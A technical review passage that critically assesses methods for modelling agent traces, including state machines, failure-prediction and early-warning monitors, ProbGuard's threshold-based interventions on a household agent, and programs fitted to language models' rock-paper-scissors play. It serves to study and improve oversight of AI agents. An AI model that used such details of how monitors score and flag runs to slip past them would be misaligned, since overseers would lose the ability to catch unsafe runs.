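A second test measures how well the machine predicts the next action. If all 24 labels were equally likely, each step of a SWE-agent trace would carry 4.59 bits of surprise. Knowing how common each label is reduces this to 2.85 bits, and knowing the machine's current state reduces it to 1.07 bits, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options (2^1.07 ≈ 2.1).

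However, a much simpler model, a table of how often each action follows each other action, predicts equally well. Cho and colleagues found that this table and their machine agree to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve collections. They have to agree almost exactly, because the machine's state is the last action. The machine shows the table as a diagram, which may be easier to read but contains no additional information about the order of actions.

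Longer histories contain more information. A logistic regression on the last seven actions reached 0.687 bits on SWE-agent, and adding the machine's state improved this only to 0.686.

The harness's message format probably explains much of this gap. SWE-agent returns the output of a command as a message labeled "user". That label accounts for 49.9% of all visits to states, and it follows nearly every edit. About half of the machine's successful predictions are therefore that a result follows a command, which the harness guarantees. If those steps are almost fully predictable, the surprise of the agent's own choices is about twice the average, or 2.1 bits, equivalent to a choice among more than four equally likely options.

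A worse problem for anyone reading the diagram is that the machine is in the same "user" state after every result, whether the agent has just edited a file, searched or run a test. If we insert a result after every action except the last in the three traces from the first section, trace 2 becomes search, result, edit, result, search, result, edit, result, test, result, submit. Last-action merging then leads every search, edit and test to the single state "result", which leads to any of the four actions, so the machine can no longer show whether the agent tests after an edit.

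The standard scores would not reveal that the machine captures almost nothing except the alternation of actions and results. Fitness is still 1.000. Precision on shuffled traces is also excellent, because only one in 462 shuffles of trace 2 preserves that alternation.

Cho and colleagues' estimates fit this explanation. On SWE-agent, knowing the last two labels instead of one lowers the uncertainty from 1.06 to 0.80 bits. Knowing a third lowers it by only another 0.01 bits. The second-to-last label is usually the agent's previous action. An analyst can avoid the problem by leaving results out of the alphabet or by attaching each result to the action that produced it.

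Another experiment tested whether reading the state machines helped a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, predict the next action in customer-service traces from an online shop. The model was right 27.6% of the time with only the trace so far, and 52.9% with typical workflows taken from successful runs by an existing method called Agent Workflow Memory. With the complete state machine, it was right 52.2% of the time. With an excerpt containing only the likely next steps from the current state and fifteen common continuations, it was right 65.1% of the time.

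The researchers chose the excerpt's format on this same collection, but the excerpt also beat the workflows on the seven others they tried, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points. The largest gain comes from a suspicious perfect score on the coding collection SWE-smith. The researchers estimate that the next action in SWE-smith has 0.63 bits of uncertainty given the last one, so it cannot be predicted correctly every time from the last action alone. A neural network they trained on the same collection predicted 85.8% of next actions correctly.

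### Predicting which runs fail

Cho and colleagues measure failure prediction by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scores give an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Replay fitness alone has an AUROC of about 0.5 because the state machine learned from both failed and successful runs and replays both. To get a useful signal, the researchers trained a classifier on how often a run visited each state, how long its messages were, how often errors occurred and how surprising its transitions were. The AUROC on held-out traces ranged from 0.703 for SWE-smith to 0.941 for the telecom help desk. It was 0.799 for SWE-agent and 0.894 for ATBench, whose labels mark unsafe runs.

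These scores depend partly on message lengths and error rates, which are not part of a state machine, so they do not measure how well the machine alone distinguishes successful runs from failed ones. A purer test is to learn one set of transition probabilities from successes and another from failures, then check which set makes a new run more likely. On SWE-agent, this method scored 0.626, while a classifier with the per-state measurements scored 0.813.

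On the telecom traces, a small neural network that used only action counts, trace length and the variety of actions scored 0.962 in cross-validation. Replacing those inputs with the per-state measurements raised the score to 0.969. The states are convenient for organizing measurements, but most of the predictive signal was available without them.

On SWE-agent, the machine learned from successes had 9 states and the one learned from failures had 25. Cho and colleagues describe the first as a focused path and the second as chaotic exploration. But all 16 additional states are rare variants in how the labeling rules parsed the tool output. The log also has about five times as many failures as successes, so any rare label is more likely to appear among the failures. The difference may therefore reflect the labels and sample sizes more than the agent's behavior. On the customer-service traces,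 the success and failure machines were identical.

Looping was associated with failure in SWE-agent runs but with success on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. Failed SWE-agent runs returned to earlier states 54.8 times on average, compared with 25.3 for successful runs. On WebArena, successful runs looped more than failed ones (9.9 times versus 6.4).

Cho and colleagues nevertheless built an early-warning monitor from such signals. It flags a SWE-agent run that keeps returning to the same states, on average 32% of the way through the run. Of the runs it flagged, 85.9% failed, compared with 84.3% of all runs, and it caught 95.5% of the failures. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged runs that failed with the share of failures caught, was 0.904 for the monitor and 0.914 for a rule that flags every run.

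Stopping every run the monitor flags would also end most of the runs that would have succeeded. By the published percentages, 843 of every 1,000 runs fail and 157 succeed. The monitor catches 805 of the failures, and these are 85.9% of its flags, so it flags 937 runs in total. Stopping flagged runs therefore saves computation mainly because almost all runs are flagged. Of the 937, 132 would have succeeded, so an operator who stopped them all would lose 84% of the successes.

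A much stricter threshold raised no false alarms on the test runs but caught only 11.3% of the failures. At the 25% mark of a run, the machine's features distinguished failures from successes modestly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.66.

### One machine for four models

The broadest claim by Cho and colleagues is that the harness shapes the topology, meaning which transitions exist, more than the language model does. They base this on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Four models from early 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) worked on the same tasks. Cho and colleagues learned one machine per company from the traces of all four models, and these machines replayed each model's traces with a fitness of 1.000.

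The perfect replay is weak evidence by itself. Before filtering, a pooled machine will always replay every trace that went into it, however different the four models are. Only rare pairs of actions in the held-out traces could have lowered the score. Learning a machine from one model and replaying another model's traces on it is a fairer test. Average fitness in that test was 0.962 for the airline, 0.972 for the shop and 0.990 for the telecom company. The models' separate machines also shared 80–92% of their transitions.

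The harness plausibly causes much of this overlap, because it imposes rules that no model can break. It gives all four models the same tools, returns a result after every tool call and waits for the customer after every agent message. But the experiment held the harness and the tasks constant, so it cannot show that the harness matters more than the model, or separate the harness's effect from that of the tasks. That would require running the same models on the same tasks under several harnesses. The *CHART* results in the first section came closer, because they cover one agent's behavior under several harnesses.

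The same overlap limits what a reader can learn from the topology. If four models have nearly the same transitions, a reader cannot tell from the diagram which one produced a trace, and replacing one model with another might leave the diagram almost unchanged. Any differences would be in how often the agent takes each transition or in what it writes there. Such differences do exist, since a failure predictor trained on one model's traces had an average AUROC of 0.877 on that model and 0.786 on the other three.

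### Labels from a language model: ATLAS

ATLAS labels steps with a language model instead of hand-written rules. The model reads all runs of a task and proposes categories for the actions and for their results. It then merges categories that mean the same thing and assigns every step in each run a pair of labels, one for the action and one for the result. An action and its result therefore form a single event, which avoids the shared "result" state that made the SWE-agent diagram uninformative. Alergia then learns a Markov chain from the labeled runs.

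Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ATLAS on a security-testing agent. On each of 12 practice machines, the agent had to find a planted weakness that gave it more access than it should have. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash made 20 attempts on each machine, with at most 20 turns per attempt, and also labeled the steps.

One of the chains shows that after the agent found the information it needed, it used that information immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. This pattern would be hard to notice in a single trace. The researchers acknowledge that the chain does not show why the agent kept exploring. The percentage is also imprecise. If it comes from one such moment in each of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 54%.

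Twenty runs are also too few to find uncommon behavior. A behavior that occurs in 5% of runs is absent from all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. Reducing that risk to 5% requires 59 runs. The chance of missing a behavior that occurs in 1% of runs is 82% with 20 runs.

#### Using the chains to guide smaller models

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested whether the chains could help two smaller models, with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the same practice machines. In the most successful version, a program tracked the small model's position in the chain. After each step, the model classified what had happened, the program moved to the corresponding state, and the chain supplied a suggestion for the next step. Each model made five attempts per machine, or 60 in total, under each condition. The researchers did not report how well the chains fit held-out runs.

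| Help given | Successes, 14 billion parameters | Successes, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (1.7%) | 3 (5.0%) |
| Most common successful path | 7 (11.7%) | 1 (1.7%) |
| Short strategy written by a larger model | 7 (11.7%) | 5 (8.3%) |
| Detailed guide written by a larger model | 13 (21.7%) | 5 (8.3%) |
| One suggestion at a time, following the chain | 23 (38.3%) | 17 (28.3%) |

The step-by-step help made a large difference, so the chains contain usable information about the tasks, but this doesn't show that they describe the original agent accurately. Each chain came from the same machine the small model then worked on, so its successful paths amounted to a worked solution. The program also discouraged repetition and detected dead ends. The study did not test the same suggestions and safeguards without a chain, so it is unclear how much the chain itself contributed.

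#### From 57 states to 7

The raw chains are large for a human reader. One had 57 states but was learned from at most 400 steps (20 runs of up to 20 turns), or about seven per state. With so little data, Alergia can rarely split one label into several states, so most of the 57 probably exist because the language model used many different pairs of labels.

To explain how the agent succeeded, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues kept only the shortest paths from the start to success and removed the loops, which reduced the 57 states to 7. The small diagram shows that the agent always explored first, and it shows which discovery mattered. Because it leaves out failures and detours, an auditor could not use it to look for unwanted behavior along the way.

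For another machine, the researchers used a different method. They kept the most likely transitions from each state, dropped the states that could no longer lead to success, and merged each group of states among which the agent could move back and forth. This reduced a chain of 41 states to 7, one of which combined 11 of the original states. They warn that such merging can hide important steps. In this case, it put a step that was important to success in a group of mostly routine exploration. The researchers plan user studies to find out whether people understand the diagrams but have not yet run them.

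### Predicates from an expert: ProbGuard

An auditor who already knows which danger to look for can build the alphabet around it. In *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), a domain expert defines what is unsafe using predicates, statements that are either true or false at each moment. Each state is a combination of their truth values. ProbGuard counts the transitions between states in a log and turns the counts into a Markov chain. It gives a small probability to transitions that never occurred in the log, unless the expert has ruled them out as impossible.

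The example is a household robot that must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are that the stove is on, that the robot is in the kitchen, and that the time limit has passed. In the learned chain, when the robot is in the kitchen and the stove is off, it turns the stove on in the next step with probability 31/184, or 16.8%.

ProbGuard then uses a model checker, a program that computes whether, or how probably, a formal model satisfies a stated requirement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on next either switches it off and finishes (probability 0.8) or leaves the kitchen (0.2). Once away, it either returns (0.7) or stays away past the limit (0.3). Let x be the probability of never becoming unsafe from the kitchen, and y the same probability from outside it. Then

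x = 0.8 + 0.2y and y = 0.7x

which gives x ≈ 0.93 and y ≈ 0.65. The model checker PRISM does this for larger chains. The operator sets a threshold, and ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below it. With a threshold of 0.9, it would leave the robot alone in the kitchen and intervene once it walked out. In the example by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, the probability falls to 0.86 as the robot plans to leave. ProbGuard adds a warning to the language model's prompt, and the robot turns off the stove first.

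With these three predicates, the chain gives the same risk one minute after the robot has left as after nine minutes, because both moments belong to the state "stove on, robot away, limit not passed". But the danger in this example grows with time. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues solve this problem for traffic rules with a deadline by adding a countdown to the state, and the stove example would need one too.

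#### Warning times and lost tasks

The warning times come from a driving simulator, where the driver combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or collision, ProbGuard always raised an alarm beforehand. With a threshold of 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, three of them less than a second ahead, and ProbGuard raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe drives. With a threshold of 0.5, it raised an alarm on 75% of the safe drives. Raising the threshold to 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds but triggered an alarm on every safe drive.

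The evidence about language models comes from a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini. When the probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, ProbGuard either stopped the run or added a warning to the prompt and let the agent reconsider. The last two columns of the table below give the results relative to the agent without a monitor.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs avoided | Completed tasks lost |
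|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | | |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

A monitor that stopped runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks by the same proportion. ProbGuard does better than that at every threshold, but its advantage is small at the strictest one, where about 87% of runs end with neither a violation nor a finished task. Warning the agent works much better than stopping it. It is unclear how much of this benefit comes from the chain, because a safety reminder might help at any moment. Giving the same reminder at random times would answer this, but the study did not test it.

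Each chain came from only 30 traces. For the household tasks, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing all the chain's safety probabilities to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would require between 530 and about 100,000 traces. They acknowledge this gap and present the monitor as useful in practice rather than certified. They add that no number of traces would make up for badly chosen predicates, because the guarantee covers errors in estimating the chain but not in defining its states.

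### Labels from an algorithm, and a test that can reject the chain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) uses a clustering algorithm to label the steps. Its system, Trace2Chain, describes each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step was a retry and any error code. It groups similar steps, chooses the number of groups that separates them most clearly, and makes each group a state. Two more states represent success and failure. The resulting chain gives the probability that a run succeeds within any given number of steps.

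Trace2Chain can also report that the chain does not fit, which makes it unusual among these methods. One check compares how long successful runs took in the log with how long they should take according to the chain. The other asks whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone, by enough to justify the larger model. It computes

ΔAIC = 2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of free probabilities in the one-state and two-state versions, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities they assign to the log. A negative value means that the ordinary chain remembers too little.

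The second check, for memory, is essential because a chain can predict when runs succeed and still give the wrong order of events. Tran-Truong and Le generated 15 logs from a process in which the next state depended on the last two. The ordinary chain passed the timing check on all 15 logs but failed the memory check on every one. On 30 logs from a process in which the next state depended only on the current one, every chain passed both checks.

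The figures that Cho and colleagues published for SWE-agent are enough for a rough memory check on a real agent. With 24 labels, a table based on one previous label has 24 × 23 = 552 free probabilities, and a table based on two has 13,248. The first term of ΔAIC is twice the difference, or about 25,400. Their log has roughly 111,000 steps, and using a second previous label reduces uncertainty about the next label by about 0.26 bits per step. Converted to natural logarithms, the second term is about 2 × 111,000 × 0.26 × 0.693, or 40,000. ΔAIC is then around −15,000, so Trace2Chain would reject the SWE-agent chain despite its fitness of 0.999.

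Tran-Truong and Le have validated their system only on simulated traces and leave real coding and customer-service runs for later. In seven simulated frameworks, the predicted share of runs that had succeeded by each step was within 0.053 of the share in held-out traces.

They do prove a result that matters for any log with tasks of mixed difficulty. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the others. A chain learned from the whole log gives a success rate of 50%, and treating repeated attempts at a task as independent gives a 3% chance of five successes in a row. The true chance for a randomly chosen task is 50%. A large gap like this shows that the log mixes situations that the chain does not distinguish.

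### What happens when the labels change

In TriCEGAR, decision trees derive the predicates from the agent's logs. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe it as a way to build the states of a Markov decision process for checking agents while they run. This makes five sources of labels:

| System | Who or what chooses the labels | What makes up a state |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | researchers, with rules for each collection | the last label |
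| ATLAS | a language model | an action and its result, split further if later behavior differs |
| ProbGuard | a domain expert | the truth values of safety predicates |
| Trace2Chain | a clustering algorithm | a group of similar steps |
| TriCEGAR | decision trees fitted to logs | predicates found by the trees |

An expert's labels are the easiest to interpret, but they can show only dangers that the expert anticipated. A language model can label unfamiliar tasks without an expert's preparation, but its categories depend on the task, so chains for two tasks may not use the same labels.

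Cho and colleagues measured how much their choice of labels matters. On SWE-agent, they replaced 18 labels with two that distinguish only who sent a message. Fitness rose from 0.999 to 1.000. The AUROC for failure prediction, using a simple set of features, was 0.663 with two labels and 0.659 with 18. They take such results as evidence that the method is robust. But a machine with two labels cannot show a person anything about searching, editing or testing, so the results also mean that neither score measures how much a reader can learn from the machine. Labels mattered more for prediction in customer service, where removing the names of the tools lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.20.

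Another experiment grouped labels by how strongly each was associated with success or failure. Across eight collections, the average AUROC was 0.722, compared with 0.679 for plain action counts. Nearly all of the improvement came from five collections, and the largest gain was on ATBench, from 0.553 to 0.696. These results use the best settings for each collection, which may exaggerate the gains. Fitness was at least 0.999 throughout, so it again didn't help in choosing between alphabets.

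They also reran ProbGuard without its expert predicates, using each action label as a state. Its best AUROC on five collections ranged from 0.525 to 0.723, while a classifier using their own features scored 0.703 to 0.941. They say ProbGuard did worse because, without predicates, it had too few visits to each state. But their own state machine also has one state per action label, so it has about as many visits to each. A more likely reason is that their classifier could use message lengths, error rates and other measurements, while ProbGuard had only the probability of reaching a state associated with failure. The comparison still shows that ProbGuard loses its main advantage when nobody can define "unsafe" in advance.

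The natural way to test automatic labels is to repeat the labeling. Tran-Truong and Le resampled their simulated traces and clustered the steps again each time. The transition probabilities varied somewhat more than when they kept the original clusters, so an error margin that treats the labels as fixed is too narrow. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did not repeat the labeling with a different language model, so their study cannot show how many of the 57 states would remain if the labeler changed.

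## Programs and rules fitted to an agent's choices

A state machine represents an agent's past as one of a fixed set of states. A short program can instead keep numbers, such as how often something has happened or how well an action has worked, and update them at every step. It can therefore represent an agent that becomes more careful with each failed attempt, which a Markov chain over action labels cannot.

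Such a program has the form

φ(uₜ, oₜ, mₜ; θ) → (pₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁)

As before, uₜ is the agent's action at step t and oₜ is the response it received. The program carries a small memory, m, from step to step and outputs a probability for each possible next action. An analyst fits the few adjustable numbers in θ, such as a learning rate, by choosing the values that make the recorded choices most probable. A reader of the code can see what the program remembers and how that memory affects the next action.

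### Rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) fitted programs of this kind to players of repeated rock-paper-scissors. A win scored 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Each game had 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. Seven bots follow a fixed rule, such as playing the move that beats their own previous one, 90% of the time. The other eight use patterns in the opponent's moves to predict the next one, then play the move that beats it. All the bots have patterns that a player can exploit, unlike a random opponent, which nobody can consistently beat.

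The human data came from an earlier study by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues had four language models play 20 games against each bot, which gave 90,000 choices per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did. These three models also found the fixed-rule bots' patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates. The open-weight model GPT OSS 120B got worse as its games went on. No player did much better than chance against the most complex fixed-rule bot.

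### What such a program looks like

This is a simplified version of the program for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

```python
def next_move(my_move, opp_move, points, memory, p):
    my_prev, opp_prev = memory.previous

    # 1. Learn how well this move pays after the previous pair of moves
    error = points - memory.value[my_prev, opp_prev, my_move]
    memory.value[my_prev, opp_prev, my_move] += p.value_rate * error

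    # 2. Learn what the opponent plays after each of its own moves
    seen = one_hot(opp_move)      # 1 for the move played, 0 for the others
    memory.follows[opp_prev] += p.opp_rate * (seen - memory.follows[opp_prev])

    # 3. Score the three possible next moves
    forecast = memory.follows[opp_move]
    score = p.w1 * memory.value[my_move, opp_move] + p.w2 * PAYOFF @ forecast
    score[my_move] += p.stickiness     # tendency to repeat oneself

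    memory.previous = (my_move, opp_move)
    return softmax(score), memory      # higher score, higher probability
```

Suppose the opponent has just played rock, and the table `follows` gives the probabilities of the opponent's next move as 0.1 for rock, 0.8 for paper and 0.1 for scissors. The program's expected points are −0.5 for playing rock, 0.2 for paper and 2.3 for scissors. If the program uses only this forecast, with a weight of 1, it plays scissors with probability 0.85.

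The table `follows` is the program's opponent model. It has 3 × 3 entries, one for each pair of consecutive moves. A one-dimensional version would record only how often the opponent plays each move. Against a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, all three frequencies are 1/3, so the forecast favors no reply. A 3 × 3 × 3 version would base its forecast on the opponent's last two moves.

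Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues found that the programs differed mainly in the size of this table:

| Player | Opponent model | What the forecast depends on |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | 3 | how often the opponent plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 3 × 3 | the opponent's last move |
| GPT 5.1 | 3 × 3 × 3 | the opponent's last two moves |

They suggest that the larger tables explain why the stronger language models won more often than people.

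### Searching for programs that fit and are simple

The researchers generated these programs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model edit programs and keeps the edits that score well. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, to problems in mathematics. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) adapted FunSearch to behavioral data from three species learning from rewards. For each species, the adapted system found programs that outperformed the best existing cognitive models.

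For rock-paper-scissors, the search worked as follows:

1. It started from a program that gives each move a probability of 1/3.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash received an existing program, a few others and their scores, and proposed edits.
3. An optimizer fitted the new program's parameters, at most ten of them, to the players' choices.
4. AlphaEvolve scored the program on fit and simplicity, and used the better programs as starting points for more edits.

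The researchers used half of the games for the search and kept the other half for evaluation. The measure of fit is roughly the typical probability that the program gave to the move the player made. Random guessing scores 0.333, and the program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491. These scores correspond to about 1.58 and 1.03 bits of surprise per move, so most of the uncertainty about the next move remained.

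The measure of simplicity is Halstead effort, a software-engineering estimate of how hard a program is to understand. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of distinct operators and operands in the code, and N₁ and N₂ the total numbers of times they appear. Then

effort = (n₁/2) · (N₂/n₂) · (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(n₁ + n₂)

The line `x = a + b * a` has three distinct operators, each used once, and three distinct operands, used four times in total, so its effort is about 36. A program twice as long that uses the same symbols takes four times the effort. The formula does not depend on what variables are called, so replacing every helpful name with a random letter would not change the score.

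Fit and simplicity conflict, so the search produces a range of programs for each player, from simple ones that fit poorly to complex ones that fit better. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues took the simplest program whose fit was within 0.005 of the best. This rule gives up a small but statistically detectable amount of accuracy to get code that is easier to read. Over a 300-round game, for example, a program with a fit of 0.491 makes the recorded moves about 21 times as probable as one with a fit of 0.486.

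*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on five datasets of human and animal choices. The best-fitting programs had, on average, 12.7 times the Halstead effort of models written by experts. A second search, which required only a minimum fit, cut the effort of the simplest programs to about a tenth. The researchers found these programs easy to understand, but often could not fully understand those simplified under the strictest fit requirement. Of the 58 programs they evaluated, 54 still fitted significantly better than the experts' models.

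### How well the programs predict

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues compared the best-fitting programs with two alternatives. The first was an extended version of a standard behavioral economics model, which combines learning from rewards with beliefs about the opponent and keeps separate records for each combination of both players' last two moves. The programs predicted every player better than this model did. The second was a recurrent neural network, which can learn many kinds of sequential pattern but is hard to interpret. The programs predicted people and GPT OSS 120B as well as the network did, and predicted the other three models better. The networks had only 8 or 16 units per layer, so this result doesn't show that the programs captured every pattern in the data.

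Another test applied each player's simplified program to the other players' games. The researchers refitted the parameters each time so that the test would compare the programs' structure. Programs swapped between people and language models, in either direction, predicted choices less well than the players' own programs did. People and language models therefore differ in a way that parameter settings cannot explain.

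The differences among the three stronger language models were much smaller. Exchanging programs among the three did not worsen the fit on Gemini 2.5 Pro's games. It worsened the fit by 0.005 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's games, which is the margin the researchers allow when choosing a simpler program, and by a clearly larger 0.017 on GPT 5.1's games. The evidence that GPT 5.1 needs a larger opponent model than the Gemini models therefore comes mostly from its own games, and the programs also differ in other ways.

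### Does a good fit reveal the mechanism?

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues call their programs hypotheses and do not claim that the players compute their moves the way the programs do. This caution is necessary because two programs that appear to describe different mechanisms can make identical predictions.

Suppose one program forecasts the opponent's next move and calculates the expected points for each reply. After each round, it moves the forecast F toward the opponent's actual move o at rate α. Another program has no opponent model. It keeps a value for each reply and, after each round, moves all three values toward the points that each reply would have earned. If R(a, o) is the payoff of reply a against move o, the updates are

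F ← (1 − α)F + α · (1 for o, 0 for the others)

V(a) ← (1 − α)V(a) + α · R(a, o)

If V(a) starts as the expected payoff of reply a under F, it remains so after every update. In the earlier example, where scissors had an expected payoff of 2.3, if the opponent plays paper and α is 0.2, the forecast becomes 0.08, 0.84 and 0.08, which raises that payoff to 2.44. The other program gets the same number directly, from 2.3 + 0.2 × (3 − 2.3). No one could tell from a log of any length whether a player models its opponent or learns the value of each reply in this way.

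The size of the opponent model should be read together with the value table, which can also hold information about the opponent. The published programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 update the values of moves the player did not make, though at different rates from the move it did make. Their value tables, which depend on both players' last moves, therefore contain some of the information that an opponent model would. The program for people has a value table of the same size but updates only the value of the move the player made. People won well above chance against the simpler bots, including ones that cycle through the moves. The human program can reproduce the wins against cycling bots only through its value table, since move frequencies are useless against them. Its one-dimensional opponent model therefore does not mean that people ignored the order of the bot's moves.

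A direct test would shrink the opponent model in the Gemini program to one dimension, refit the parameters and measure how much the fit and the predicted win rate fall. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues report no such test. They show that almost all well-fitting programs for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro include value learning and that most include an opponent model. But one language model proposed all the programs, and its prompt told it to act as an expert in behavioral game theory who writes models of human behavior. It would probably have used these familiar ideas often even if others fitted equally well.

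The playing conditions also differed. In each round, the language models received a written record of the whole game and were told to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw the result of each round but had to remember the earlier ones. The larger opponent models might therefore partly reflect better access to the history. Showing people the full record, or giving the language models only the latest round, could test this. Each of the language models' moves was a separate query, and only the written record carried over between rounds. The program's running table therefore summarizes how that record affects the next move, and the language model does not store such a table between rounds.

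### Testing programs beyond their fit

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a program that reproduces an answer is also the one that generated it. To explain a wrong answer to a visual puzzle, the method has a language model edit a correct program until the program gives the same wrong answer as a particular person or AI model. The researchers tested this on 148 wrong answers that they had generated with known programs. With enough edits allowed, the method found a matching program for all but one answer, but it recovered the original program only about two-thirds of the time. A single answer is weak evidence. Choices from a 300-round game would rule out many more alternatives, though not mathematically equivalent ones.

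Averages over many programs may be more reliable than any single program. When GPT OSS 120B reasoned at high effort, the programs that reproduced its errors were on average 18.6% shorter than comparable programs for correct answers. At low effort, they were 29.3% shorter. LeGris and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses simpler rules when it reasons less.

A program can also fit well because it uses the choice it is supposed to predict or anything that happened after it. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) check for both in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*. To detect the use of later data, they alter later entries and see whether earlier predictions change. When they turned off all their validity checks in one planning experiment, the average error score fell from 221 to 199, but some of the accepted programs were using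 the choice they had to predict. The rock-paper-scissors programs cannot do this because they receive only completed rounds.

Kwon and colleagues also found two valid explanations for the same behavior. In a task where the best option occasionally changes, a standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad surprises. The search found a program that fits better and instead assumes that people forget the value of options they haven't chosen recently. If the new program is right, people should be slower to return to an option the longer they have left it alone, and an analyst could check this.

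Kasenberg and colleagues tested a new prediction from one of their programs for human choices. The program appeared to adjust the value of an option gradually after each reward, but when they simplified it, they found that it could replace the old value with the latest reward. The simplified program predicted that the most recent reward should encourage people to repeat a choice, while earlier rewards should encourage them to switch. They went back to the data and found this pattern. Because the standard model predicts the opposite effect for earlier rewards, this finding supports the mechanism more strongly than another small gain in fit would.

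The additional tests of the rock-paper-scissors programs are weaker. The programs reproduced the players' win rates well, but each program chose every move from the real history of the game, so its mistakes could not accumulate. When the researchers multiplied all payoffs by ten, the fit of the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.491 to 0.462. They call this drop minor, but it is almost six times the margin they used to choose the program.

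### Keeping several programs

An analyst who cannot tell which program is right can keep several. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ROTE that does this. A language model reads part of a trace and writes many short programs that might explain it. ROTE then weights each program by how well it predicts the recorded actions. Each program gives probability 1 − ε to the action it predicts and divides ε equally among the others. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02, so each mistake makes the program 45 times less likely relative to one that predicted the action correctly. ROTE predicts the next action by a weighted vote among the most likely programs.

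ROTE has been tested on behavior closer to the logs of working agents than rock-paper-scissors is. In one test, language-model agents did chores in a simulated home using 19 high-level tools. ROTE predicted their next tool better than a fine-tuned language model, a language model that predicted the action directly, and a method that inferred the agent's goals. However, the test covered only one step near the end of each trace and left out the details of each tool call.

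Jha and colleagues also compared free-form programs with programs that had to take the form of a state machine. The restriction made no difference for simple scripted agents in a grid world, but it made predictions significantly worse for the household agents.

### Trees and rules that need more than a log

Earlier methods produced readable models by interacting with the agent. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, which turns a trained policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. As described in *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents at once, VIPER runs its current tree in the environment and queries the original policy for its action in each situation the tree reaches. It adds these actions to its data, trains a new tree and repeats the process, keeping the best tree at the end.

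VIPER gives the most weight to situations where a mistake would lose the most reward. The weight is V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the expected reward from following the original policy from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a first and then following the policy. A situation where the worst action would lose 10 points gets ten times the weight of one where it would lose 1.

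All this requires an environment to run the tree in, a policy that can be queried about new situations, and access to the policy's estimated rewards or action probabilities. A log provides none of these. An analyst can still train an ordinary decision tree on logged actions, but if the tree makes a mistake that leads to an unfamiliar situation, the log doesn't show what the agent would have done there.

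The trees can also be hard to read. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best balance between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that people cannot work through deep trees by hand, even though each decision has an explicit rule.

Verma, Srivastava and colleagues instead learn planning rules, which specify the conditions an action requires and the changes it causes. For a coding agent, a rule might be that submitting requires a finished edit and closes the task. Such rules describe what the agent can do, but not what it will choose to do. An action can require a condition, forbid it or ignore it, and can make it true, make it false or leave it unchanged. That gives nine possibilities for each pair of action and condition, so even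 four actions and three conditions allow 9¹², or about 280 billion, rule sets.

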